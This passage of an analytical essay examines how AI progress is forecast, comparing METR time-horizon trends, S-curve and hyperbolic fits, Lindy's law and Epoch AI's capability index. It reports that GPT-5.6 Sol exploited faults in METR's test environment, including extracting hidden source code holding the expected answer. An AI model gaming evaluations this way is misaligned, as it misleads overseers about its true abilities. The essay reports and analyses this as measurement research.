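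Cotra also doubted whether the measure would stay meaningful for long tasks. A team can divide a month-long project into pieces, which it can't usefully do with fixing a single bug. If AI models learn to divide long projects and keep good records, a model that can handle 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any length. One of Cotra's colleagues therefore proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team needs. Cotra expected some of the difficulty to remain, because splitting up a six-month project cleanly might take two months.

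### Why the series is hard to read at the top

Measuring a 20-hour horizon requires many tasks of around 20 hours, and METR had very few. None of the tasks in its enlarged set lasted more than 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the set as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracking page in May 2026, it warned there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

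The lengths of the longest tasks are mostly estimates, because METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR found that such estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, and that one in five is off by more than a factor of four. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data give 18 hours for the easy version of the contributor's task and ten hours for the hard version. Random errors like these tend to inflate the highest horizons, because overestimated tasks are overrepresented among those with the longest estimates.

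The fitted curve can also give odd results when there are few long tasks. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to show success on every task under 15 minutes, better than its real results, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. This happened because occasional failures on easy tasks make the logistic curve slope more gently, which moves the 50% point further out. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

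*How to game the METR plot* argues that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task is almost certain to continue the trend, and that METR mostly adds models it expects to set records. This could explain why the line keeps rising, but not why it has become steeper.

Cheating made the problem especially serious in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model exploited faults in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts.

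| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these values robust. Under its usual rule, the model ranks slightly below Opus 4.6, but under the most generous rule, it has already passed the one-month horizon that the original paper forecast for around 2029. METR instead relied on other evidence, including test scores from OpenAI, and judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

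### Measurements since September 2026

METR's next evaluations relied less on the old tasks. In September 2026, METR (2026) examined Claude Opus 5.5 with five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. In early November, it reported on the pace of progress at Anthropic, using a benchmark index instead of time horizons. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

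On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an updated version of METR's plot in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report in The Information that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a human roughly one working week. The same report gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted for 2026 or 2027 has therefore not yet appeared.

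If a working week means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, Cotra's original median of 24 hours was too low, but her revised guess of more than 100 hours looks too high with six weeks of the year left. The comparison is rough because METR has changed the tasks. A one-month horizon is two doublings from 40 hours. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, models would reach it by about the middle of 2027, well before the interval that Kwa and colleagues published.

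### From test tasks to ordinary work

According to the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. The headline number doesn't capture this weakness. Newsroom America links it to training, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

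METR has warned in a note against several common misreadings of the time horizon. The horizon measures how much human labour a model can replace on a task, not how long the model can work unattended, and models usually finish much faster than people do. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean people can safely hand over every two-hour job, since some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. METR can't measure horizons at a 99% success rate, because that would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones.

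According to the note, horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. They are similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. Longer horizons also don't translate directly into saved labour. A model with twice the horizon may need half as many interventions, but each one can take longer because the person has more code to understand. The author treats individual values as rough, but still stands by the slope of the long-run trend and the extrapolation to a one-month horizon around 2030.

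Most of the tasks are also tidier than real work. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones on 16 features that make work messy, such as unclear goals or the need to coordinate with others. Each additional feature lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. They found no sign that models were improving more slowly on the messier tasks, which would mean messiness delays progress without changing its rate.

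Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) reports, using internal OpenAI data, that the length of real research tasks the company's models complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The stricter success rate alone doesn't explain the gap, because METR's 80% horizons had grown as fast as its 50% horizons. Four months is only about one doubling time at METR's recent pace, so the shortfall could be temporary. The two sets of tasks may also differ in kind. The longer tasks in METR's original paper averaged 3.2 of the 16 messy features and none had more than eight, whereas the researchers thought writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15.

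## S-curves fitted to AI progress

METR's trend line has no ceiling, so it will never predict a slowdown. Several researchers have fitted S-curves to AI progress instead. Three of these fits use quite different data, but all place the fastest growth near the end of their data. That is a reason for caution, because data that end near the point of fastest growth contain little information about the ceiling.

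### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

The logistic curve can be rewritten to show the date of its inflection point, m:

Y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−(t−m)/w))

L is the ceiling, as before, and w, in years, sets how gradual the rise is. Long before m, the exponential term is much larger than 1, and the curve is nearly

Y(t) ≈ L·e^((t−m)/w)

Making the ceiling of a logistic curve ten times higher multiplies Y by ten. Moving the inflection point later by w·ln 10 divides the early values of Y by about ten, so the two changes together leave the early part of the curve almost unchanged.

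The early curve doubles every w·ln 2 years, so the delay is 3.3 doubling times, or about 23 months at METR's original doubling time of seven months. Two forecasters can therefore agree on every past measurement even though one expects a ceiling ten times higher, reached about two years later.

The two curves separate slowly. The table follows both, again with a seven-month doubling time.

| Lower curve, as a share of its ceiling | Time relative to its inflection point | Curve with the tenfold ceiling |
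|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46 months before | 1% higher |
| 10% | 22 months before | 10% higher |
| 25% | 11 months before | 29% higher |
| 50% | At the inflection point | 82% higher |
| 80% | 14 months after | 3.6 times as high |
| 90% | 22 months after | 5.3 times as high |

These gaps are much smaller than the errors in AI measurements. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from less than half the central estimate to more than five times it, so a difference of 82% is well within the uncertainty for one model. Averaging over many models reduces this uncertainty, but a forecaster still needs data from well past the inflection point to be confident of the ceiling.

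### A logistic curve for METR's time horizons

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania fitted a logistic curve to the 50% time horizons of the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They dated the curve's inflection point to 6 June 2025 and concluded that AI capabilities might plateau soon.

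METR had tried the same type of curve on its earlier data and placed the inflection point far in the future. The results probably differ because the two teams measured error differently. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for weak and strong models. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error of the horizon itself. Their curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. They don't give a unit, but it must be minutes squared, because a typical error of five hours would be longer than any horizon in their data.

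Squared error in minutes depends mostly on the newest models, which have the longest horizons. A curve that gives eight minutes for a model with a four-minute horizon is wrong by a factor of two but adds only 16 to the total, while a 10% miss on a 160-minute horizon adds 256. METR's average of 340 over 15 models implies a total of about 5,100, which a single miss of 71 minutes would be enough to produce.

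The logistic curve gets its low score by fitting models from 2024 and 2025 well, but it fits older models poorly. A rough refit to METR's values for the same 15 models puts GPT-4's horizon at well under a minute, although METR measured about four minutes. In its early phase, the refitted curve doubles about every 80 days, far faster than the horizons of models from 2019 to 2023 grew.

### Base ability times reasoning ability

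Ge and colleagues' second model gives a reason to expect a slowdown. It divides an AI system's ability into base ability, which comes from the system's size and training data, and reasoning ability, which comes from further training to work through problems step by step. That further training began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. On their account, base ability was already levelling off by then because further scaling had become so expensive, and reasoning ability kept the overall trend going. In the model, reasoning ability would later level off too.

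For a reasoning model released on date d, the time horizon is

h = γ₁·b(d)·(1 + γ₂·r(d))

Here b is base ability and r is reasoning ability, each a logistic curve that rises from 0 to 1. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. For a model without reasoning, the bracket equals 1. The researchers multiply the two abilities, arguing that reasoning is of no use without a strong base model and greatly improves one that is already strong.

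Fitting this formula to the results of individual tasks gave an inflection point of 21 November 2024 for base ability and one of 6 June 2026 for reasoning, the latter about four months after the paper was published.

They also tried exponential curves for b and r, and flexible curves called splines. The average squared error was 204 with logistic curves, 512 with splines and 2,875 with exponentials. They took this as evidence that logistic growth is more plausible, but the large error for exponentials casts doubt on the whole comparison. If γ₂ is close to zero, the exponential version reduces to METR's plain exponential, which scored 340. A formula can't fit worse than a special case of itself if both are fitted by the same criterion. The large error must therefore come at least partly from the fitting method, and is weak evidence about the shape of the curve.

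Ge and colleagues support the model with a theorem about products of logistic curves. They take k technologies whose inflection points are evenly spaced, α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α)·σ(x − 2α)·…·σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and α is at least 2. They prove that the product passes through three phases.

1. Up to time 0, f stays within a factor of five of an exponential that grows at rate k.

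2. Between time 0 and the last inflection point, f is roughly exp(−(α/2)·(k − x/α)²). Its growth rate is about k − x/α, which falls steadily.

3. After the last inflection point, f lies between one quarter and its ceiling of 1.

In the proof, each factor represents one technology and grows like e^x until its own inflection point, then settles near 1. While all k factors are rising, their growth rates add up to k, and this total falls by 1 each time a factor levels off. With three technologies, overall ability might double every two months while all three are improving, every three months once one has levelled off, and every six months once two have, and then stop growing when the third levels off.

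In this theorem, growth can only slow down, but in METR's data horizons have grown faster since 2024 than over the whole period. Growth can speed up in the fitted formula because the "1 +" in the bracket keeps reasoning from contributing much while it is still weak. The theorem leaves that term out, so it describes a simpler function than the one the researchers fitted. The theorem also assumes a fixed list of technologies, so growth has to end once the list runs out. It doesn't cover whether researchers will add to the list.

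Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They judged every curve on the same data they used to fit it, and their second model has more parameters than METR's. They call the comparison of errors unfair because the teams fitted their curves in different ways, and they say the multiplication of abilities needs substantial further work to validate. They also consider continued exponential growth plausible and say they aim to show how fragile such forecasts are. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position*, keeps that stated aim but changes the title from a question to an assertion that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially.

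### Testing both models

Ge and colleagues don't report the ceiling of their simple curve, but the rough refit gives about 102 minutes at the inflection point, which implies a ceiling twice as high, at about 205 minutes (3.4 hours).

The preprint, dated 9 February 2026, omits Claude Opus 4.5, which had already passed that ceiling. Anthropic released the model in November 2025, the same month as the newest model in the preprint's data, and its estimated horizon was about five hours. That estimate predates METR's enlarged set of tasks, so it is on the same scale as the ceiling. A single estimate near the top of METR's range is too uncertain to refute a curve, but including it would have raised the ceiling.

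Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February with a horizon of about 12 hours, 3.5 times the ceiling. METR measured it with the enlarged set of tasks, which had raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives 5.3 hours, still less than half of the estimate for Opus 4.6. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy" (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Whether the measurement rules out the ceiling depends, however, on the lower end of METR's interval, which is 5.3 hours, the same as the raised ceiling. By November 2026, models had reportedly completed a working week's worth of human work, and the ceiling was clearly too low.

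METR's original seven-month trend forecast just over three hours for Opus 4.6, little better than the logistic curve's forecast. A shorter doubling time would fit METR's line to the new results, and a higher ceiling and later inflection point would do the same for a logistic curve. The test therefore refutes the ceiling and date that Ge and colleagues estimated, but not the idea that AI progress will eventually follow an S-curve.

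The second model is harder to test. It gives nearly the same forecasts as METR's line until about 3 July 2026, so it also missed Opus 4.6. Its distinctive prediction is a plateau after that date.

The formula limits how high that plateau can be. Reasoning ability reaches half its ceiling on 6 June 2026, so further improvement in reasoning can at most double the horizon. Base ability passed its halfway point in 2024, so it can contribute less than another doubling. The final horizon must therefore be less than four times its value on 6 June. Extending METR's seven-month doubling trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a horizon of about four and a half hours in early June, which puts the plateau below about 18 hours.

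METR's original series could not test this prediction, so the second model remains untested on that scale. Nguyen and Fithian note that the series ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, two months before the forecasts diverge, and METR also considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

Other measures mostly point away from a plateau. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially in METR's November update. A horizon of one working week would be more than twice the 18-hour limit, though METR's change of tasks makes the comparison inexact. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). However, METR acknowledges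 that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld had several plausible interpretations.

Results from ordinary research are less clear. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks lasting four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These figures don't separate the months before July from those after. The slow growth between June and October that Naam found in OpenAI's data is the best support so far for the second model, though it may be only a pause.

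### Counting AI systems and papers

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, fitted S-curves to a much longer record. Their target was the singularity, the idea that AI will surpass humans in every respect and then improve itself at runaway speed. AI research has gone through three waves of enthusiasm since the 1950s, with two slumps between them, and the researchers reasoned that the whole history might be a sum of logistic curves, one for each wave:

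Y(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t−mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Each wave i has its own ceiling aᵢ, inflection point mᵢ and width wᵢ. The main data set is a running total of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. The fit gave these values:

| Wave | Systems the wave eventually adds, aᵢ | Fastest growth, mᵢ | Width in years, wᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 1957 | 2.3 |
| Second | 63 | 1993 | 7.3 |
| Third | 1,665 | Mid-2024 | 4.3 |

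As a check, Jin and colleagues fitted a single logistic curve to the running total of AI papers on the preprint server arXiv from 2008 to 2023, and found an inflection point in late 2024. From the two data sets, they concluded that the current wave was growing fastest around 2024 and would fade around 2035 to 2040 "if no fundamental technological innovation emerges". They inferred that a singularity was unlikely in the foreseeable future.

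The later dates follow from the researchers' convention that a wave ends at m + 2σ, where σ = πw/√3 is the standard deviation of the corresponding bell curve. A logistic curve has reached about 97% of its ceiling at that point, which falls in 2040 for systems and 2036 for papers. The forecast thus depends entirely on m and w, and both inflection points lie after the data end in 2023. The fit puts the third wave at only about 42% of its ceiling for systems and 35% for papers in that year.

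Counts are much less noisy than time horizons, so the fit does contain some information about the ceiling. The S-curve explained 99.96% of the variation in the number of systems, against 94.5% for an exponential. But running totals are smooth, and many flexible curves fit them closely. Jin and colleagues also tried the log-periodic power law, which comes from research on financial bubbles and usually describes growth that accelerates towards a critical date. It explained 99.95% of the variation, almost as much as the S-curve, which levels off. Its average percentage error was higher, at 15% against 3% for the S-curve.

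The results for individual fields are also hard to accept. The fits place the inflection point for papers on computation and language, the field that includes language models, in early 2022, several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The inflection point for papers on human-computer interaction is almost five years later. If the fits were measuring a common wave of AI progress, one would expect the language papers to be closer to its centre.

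Even a perfect forecast of these model and paper counts would predict activity rather than ability. Each model adds one to the total, whether it can write a sentence or a working program. Suppose ten companies each release one notable model a year, and each model can do tasks twice as long as its predecessor could. The total grows linearly while ability grows exponentially. If high costs then drive out five of the companies, the total will grow more slowly, but ability might keep growing at the same rate. The number of papers also depends on how many researchers there are and how often they publish.

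The sum of logistic curves also can't predict a new wave, because the researchers choose the number of terms. They used three for the whole field and two for industry, matching the waves they knew about. By their estimates, a forecaster using the same method in the mid-1960s would have predicted that the total would level off at about 15 systems, and one using it as the second wave faded would have predicted roughly 80. Each would have missed a wave larger than all the earlier ones combined. The researchers estimate that the third wave will add 26 times as many systems as the second.

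Jin and colleagues accept part of this. They observe that each wave began before the previous one ended, and they expect the fourth to emerge quietly as the third ends. They hope for new breakthroughs before then and summarise their outlook as short-term pessimism and long-term optimism. The conclusion about the singularity therefore assumes that no such breakthrough comes soon, and the data can't show whether one will.

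### Modis's case against a singularity

Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a business forecaster, has argued against a singularity for more than two decades. He starts from the view that growth under competition, whether of a species or a product's sales, follows an S-curve. The slope of an S-curve is a bell-shaped curve, so the pace of change should rise, peak and fall. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) estimated that the complexity of human society had peaked "around our times" and would soon decline.

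Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, sets out the calculation. He lists 14 milestones in human history, from the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago to AI, which he dates to 2023. A milestone's importance, he proposes, is the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumes that all 14 are equally important. The complexity that each milestone adds is therefore

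ΔC = I / ΔT

where I is the common importance and ΔT the number of years until the next milestone. Shorter gaps mean more added complexity. With I set to 1, the Internet, which he dates to 1995, adds 1/28, or 0.036, because AI followed 28 years later.

Modis fitted the slope of a logistic curve to the values for the first 13 milestones, with milestone number rather than year on the horizontal axis. The curve peaks at 13.7, between the Internet and AI. It gives AI a value of about 0.037, and inverting the formula puts the next milestone 1/0.037, or 27 years, later, which is the basis for his forecast of a milestone around 2050. He expects that milestone to involve bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing, and to add less complexity than AI did. On the same curve, the following milestone would come about 35 years after that.

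The fit is close, with an R² of 0.98, but it depends heavily on the list of milestones. Modis's last milestone combines AI with big data and social media, which were widespread long before 2023. If social media and smartphones had their own milestone in 2010, the 28-year gap would become gaps of 15 and 13 years, the added complexity would rise to 0.067 and 0.077, and the curve would still be climbing steeply with no sign of a peak. Modis says he checked his milestones with Nobel laureates and other reputable sources, which helps to show that the events are important but not that they are equally important, as his method assumes. He calls that assumption a simplification and the whole approach a heuristic.

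Modis cites population growth as support for his forecast. He estimates that it peaked in 1997, about 25 years before the peak in complexity, which is roughly the time a newborn needs to grow up and contribute to society. He doesn't claim that this match proves causation. A causal link would depend on people continuing to produce the innovations, but in a singularity machines would take over that work. A technology as important as AI or the Internet appearing in the 2030s would contradict his forecast.

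### How long an unexplained trend may last

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander replied to forecasts of this kind in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that every exponential must end, but complains that people who know this tend to assume the end is now.

Alexander gives three examples of experts wrongly predicting that a trend was about to level off. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates in various countries would stabilize, but they kept falling. Official forecasters repeatedly expected additions of solar capacity to stop growing. Ge and colleagues fitted a curve to AI progress, and the next model released was far above it. These examples show that experts make this mistake, but not how often, because Alexander chose predictions that were wrong and didn't count those that were right.

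He uses the airspeed record as an example of a real ceiling. Propeller aircraft improved until they approached their physical limits, then jets took over and did the same. In all, three or four generations of engine raised the record, which stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for a faster technology.

As with Intel's chips, the trend outlasted each technology, but it ended for economic reasons that weren't apparent from the speeds alone. Alexander suggests that a good engineer and a good economist could have predicted the end. If AI follows the same pattern, the useful question is what could replace reasoning models and who would pay for the replacement.

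For a trend that nobody understands well enough to analyse in this way, Alexander proposes a default known as Lindy's law: expect it to last about as long again as it has lasted already. The argument assumes that the present is a random moment in the trend's life. Let a be its age so far and T its total length. The fraction a/T is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts more than s further years if T is greater than a + s, which means that a/T is less than a/(a + s). So

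P(at least s more years) = a / (a + s)

If a trend that has lasted a years has a probability of a/(a + s) of lasting at least s more, that probability is one half when s = a. Alexander dates the current era of AI to 2019, which makes it seven years old and gives it an even chance of lasting at least another seven. The chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. Alexander describes seven years as the average remaining duration, but it is the median. The average is infinite under this formula because the probability of lasting longer falls too slowly as s increases.

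The answer depends on when the trend began. If it began with OpenAI's GPT-1, which Alexander dates to 2017, the chance that it ends within two years falls to 18%. If it began in 2024, when METR's time horizons started growing faster, the chance rises to about 50%. The later date arguably fits his wording better, since he says that the wait for a trend to change shape should match the time since its last change. However, the 2024 change was an acceleration, and the rule doesn't predict whether growth will next speed up or slow down.

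The rule's assumption that people observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful. Few people asked about AI trends in 2019, and many do now, after years of rapid growth. If people become interested in a trend mainly when it is growing fastest, they tend to observe it later in its life than they would at a random moment, and the rule overestimates how long it has left. Newspapers, for example, write most about an epidemic near its peak.

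The rule also does not give a rate of growth. Starting from a time horizon of 12 hours, seven more years of doubling every seven months would multiply it by about 4,000, taking AI to tasks of roughly 25 working years. Doubling every four months would multiply it by about two million, taking AI to tasks of more than 12,000 working years.

Alexander offers Lindy's law only for cases of complete ignorance, but AI forecasters know roughly how fast companies are building data centres and what these cost. He thinks that anyone who predicts a plateau should either model causes like these or explain why Lindy's law doesn't apply. Ge and colleagues partly did the first by specifying a cause in their second model, the exhaustion of gains from reasoning. However, they had no independent measurement of how much more reasoning could contribute, and took the date from the curve.

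## Comparing curve shapes, and the scale on which AI capability is measured

Ge and colleagues scored their curves on the same data they had used to fit them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, describes a stricter comparison in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). Eight curves were judged on how well they predicted results that came after the data used to fit them.

### Eight curves and four measures

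Epoch AI applied the curves to four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the institute's own score for each model, which combines results from many benchmarks (standardised tests)
- the natural logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools.

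In the formulas below, y is the score and t is the time in years since the first result. The remaining values are fitted to the data.

| Curve | Formula | Progress it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A jump and a new rate when reasoning models arrive |
| Piecewise line | A line with at most one bend | A change of rate at one date |
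| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | Slight acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Acceleration by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Growth to infinity at t₀ |

The time horizons are already logarithms, so a single straight line means exponential growth in hours, and an exponential curve means that the growth rate itself rises exponentially.

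The researchers tested the curves with a series of hindcasts. For the ECI, they fitted each curve to results up to June 2024 and compared its predictions with later results. They then added one result at a time through the rest of the record, refitting the curve and repeating the comparison each time. Their main score was the typical error over the six months after each cut-off. They also prepared the data in four ways, partly because frequent releases can look like faster progress, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

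The reasoning split predicted best for the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test shows that progress sped up but doesn't settle its current rate.

This result is more useful for explaining the past acceleration than for predicting the next one. Epoch AI chose its curves in 2026, when reasoning models were already well known. A forecaster in mid-2024, a few months before OpenAI's o1-preview, had no reason to draw a second line. The word "reasoning" also covers several changes that came within a few months of each other, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation used for each answer.

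WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not targeted the benchmark's restricted conditions. The three measures that did accelerate draw mostly on programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test for acceleration may have missed a real change.

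None of the eight curves has a ceiling. The piecewise line can bend downwards, but it never levels off, and the researchers did not allow the quadratic or the log-augmented line to slow down at all. Their study therefore can't test whether AI progress follows an S-curve.

### Curves that reach infinity

The hyperbolic curve is the most dramatic of the eight. Applied directly to the time horizon H, it has the form

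H(t) = A / (t₁ − t)^q

Here t₁ is the date at which the horizon becomes infinite, A sets the scale and q sets how the curve approaches that date. With q = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes eight months, the second takes four and the third two, so infinitely many doublings fit into 16 months. This kind of growth could occur if better AI sped up AI research.

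Soon after METR published its result for GPT-5, Valentin2026, a user of the forum LessWrong, claimed that a hyperbola fitted METR's data better than an exponential. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* put the infinite horizon at 6 November 2025 with q = 1, 6 May 2026 with q = 2 and 15 November 2026 with q = 3. Valentin2026 added that an infinite horizon would mean only that AI could do any task a professional software engineer can do, which need not include making research breakthroughs.

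Valentin2026's comparison had the same kind of mismatch as the comparison between Ge and colleagues' curve and METR's. Valentin2026 had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons but the exponential to their logarithms, then compared the errors in the horizons, which favours the hyperbola. gjm's *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than exponential model* refitted both curves to the horizons and to their logarithms.

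| Curve | Total error when fitted to horizons | Total error when fitted to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.107 | 1.29 |
| Hyperbolic | 0.209 (with q = 2) | About 6.9 |

The exponential fits better either way. Valentin2026 accepted the correction and added a notice to the top of the post. No infinite horizon had appeared by November 2026, when the best models reportedly managed tasks of about a working week. A higher q puts the infinite horizon later, such as May 2027 for q = 4, but the author had ruled out values above 3 as implausible. In a June 2026 study of models working without a chain of thought (written-out intermediate reasoning), the exponential also fitted best, though narrowly, with an R² of 0.87 against 0.82 for a hyperbola and 0.46 for a straight line.

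gjm did not conclude that the exponential must be right. An S-curve and a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, both looked as good on the same data, yet one predicts much slower growth in future and the other much faster.

A fuller statistical analysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, reached a similar conclusion in 2026. It estimates the models' abilities and the trend together, and it allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. The author tried four shapes for the growth of ability, measured on a logarithmic scale. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differ by years. Some forecasters treat a horizon of 125 years as the point at which AI could automate coding. On average, the straight line reaches that horizon in July 2032, the power law in June 2030 and the quadratic in December 2029. The S-curve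 almost never reaches it.

A METR researcher objected that the analysis left out models from before 2024, which might not fit the more curved shapes. The author added them, and the four shapes still scored nearly the same. The author also tried a curve that reaches an infinite horizon at a finite date. The estimated date hardly moved from the author's starting assumption, so METR's data contain almost no information about whether or when such a date might come.

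The case for a hyperbola also depends on what the forecaster measures. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing models' success rates with those of METR's human testers, who also failed many long tasks, instead of with a fixed rate. The post finds more support for faster-than-exponential growth on that measure than on METR's.

### How Epoch AI estimates the ECI

The ECI follows the approach of item response theory, which examiners use to compare candidates who have answered different questions. The theory estimates the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each question from the same set of answers, so a correct answer to a hard question counts for more. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treat AI models as the candidates and whole benchmarks as the questions:

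score(m, b) = σ(α_b·(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α_b is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73% and a model two units above it scores 88%.

The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about seven scores per model. They used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models. If GPT-2 and GPT-4 share an easy benchmark, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 share a hard one, the fit can place all three on one scale.

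Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so the scores alone don't determine where zero is. They don't determine the size of the unit either. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. According to Epoch AI, the published index now uses 41 benchmarks and has no maximum. Its scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

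Standard item response theory uses the answer to each question, but many developers publish only an overall score for each benchmark, so the ECI uses these overall scores. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would give that benchmark twice the weight.

From 2023 onwards, the capability of the best models rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year. The fit uses no dates, so the method does not force the trend to be linear. A search for a change of pace found that the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. That search is only moderately reliable, since it also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated records that had none.

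### Why one measure gives a line and the other an exponential

METR's success curve is nearly the same equation. With t as the human time for a task and h as the model's time horizon, it can be written as

p = σ(β·(ln h − ln t))

In METR's analysis, the logarithm of a model's horizon, ln h, corresponds to capability in the ECI, and the logarithm of human time corresponds to difficulty. If ln h rises linearly, h rises exponentially. The main difference is that METR's analysis has a slope β for each model, while the ECI has a slope for each benchmark.

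Ho and colleagues checked the link on models that had both measures and found

h = exp(3.69·C − 4.58)

with h in minutes and an R² of 0.85. The horizons in this table come from that formula.

| Model | Estimated capability, C | Horizon from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 8 minutes |
| o1 (high setting) | 2.28 | 46 minutes |
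| GPT-5 (high setting) | 2.65 | 3 hours |

A gain of 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5 corresponds to a horizon 48 times as long. At 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows 7.6-fold each year and doubles about every four months. Epoch AI equates one doubling with roughly five points on the published scale. The gentle line and the steep exponential therefore show much the same progress.

Ho and colleagues also extended the line to October 2028 and converted the result into a forecast time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The same method would have slightly underestimated progress if they had used it in September 2024, just before reasoning models appeared.

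### Lewis's objection to every scale

The same progress can look steady or explosive, and Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that neither picture is right, because no measure of AI capability has equal intervals. One more degree Celsius always means the same rise in temperature, but one more point on an AI index may not always mean the same improvement in ability. Scores can usually show which of two models is better but not how much better, which we would need to know to call progress "exponential" or "slowing".

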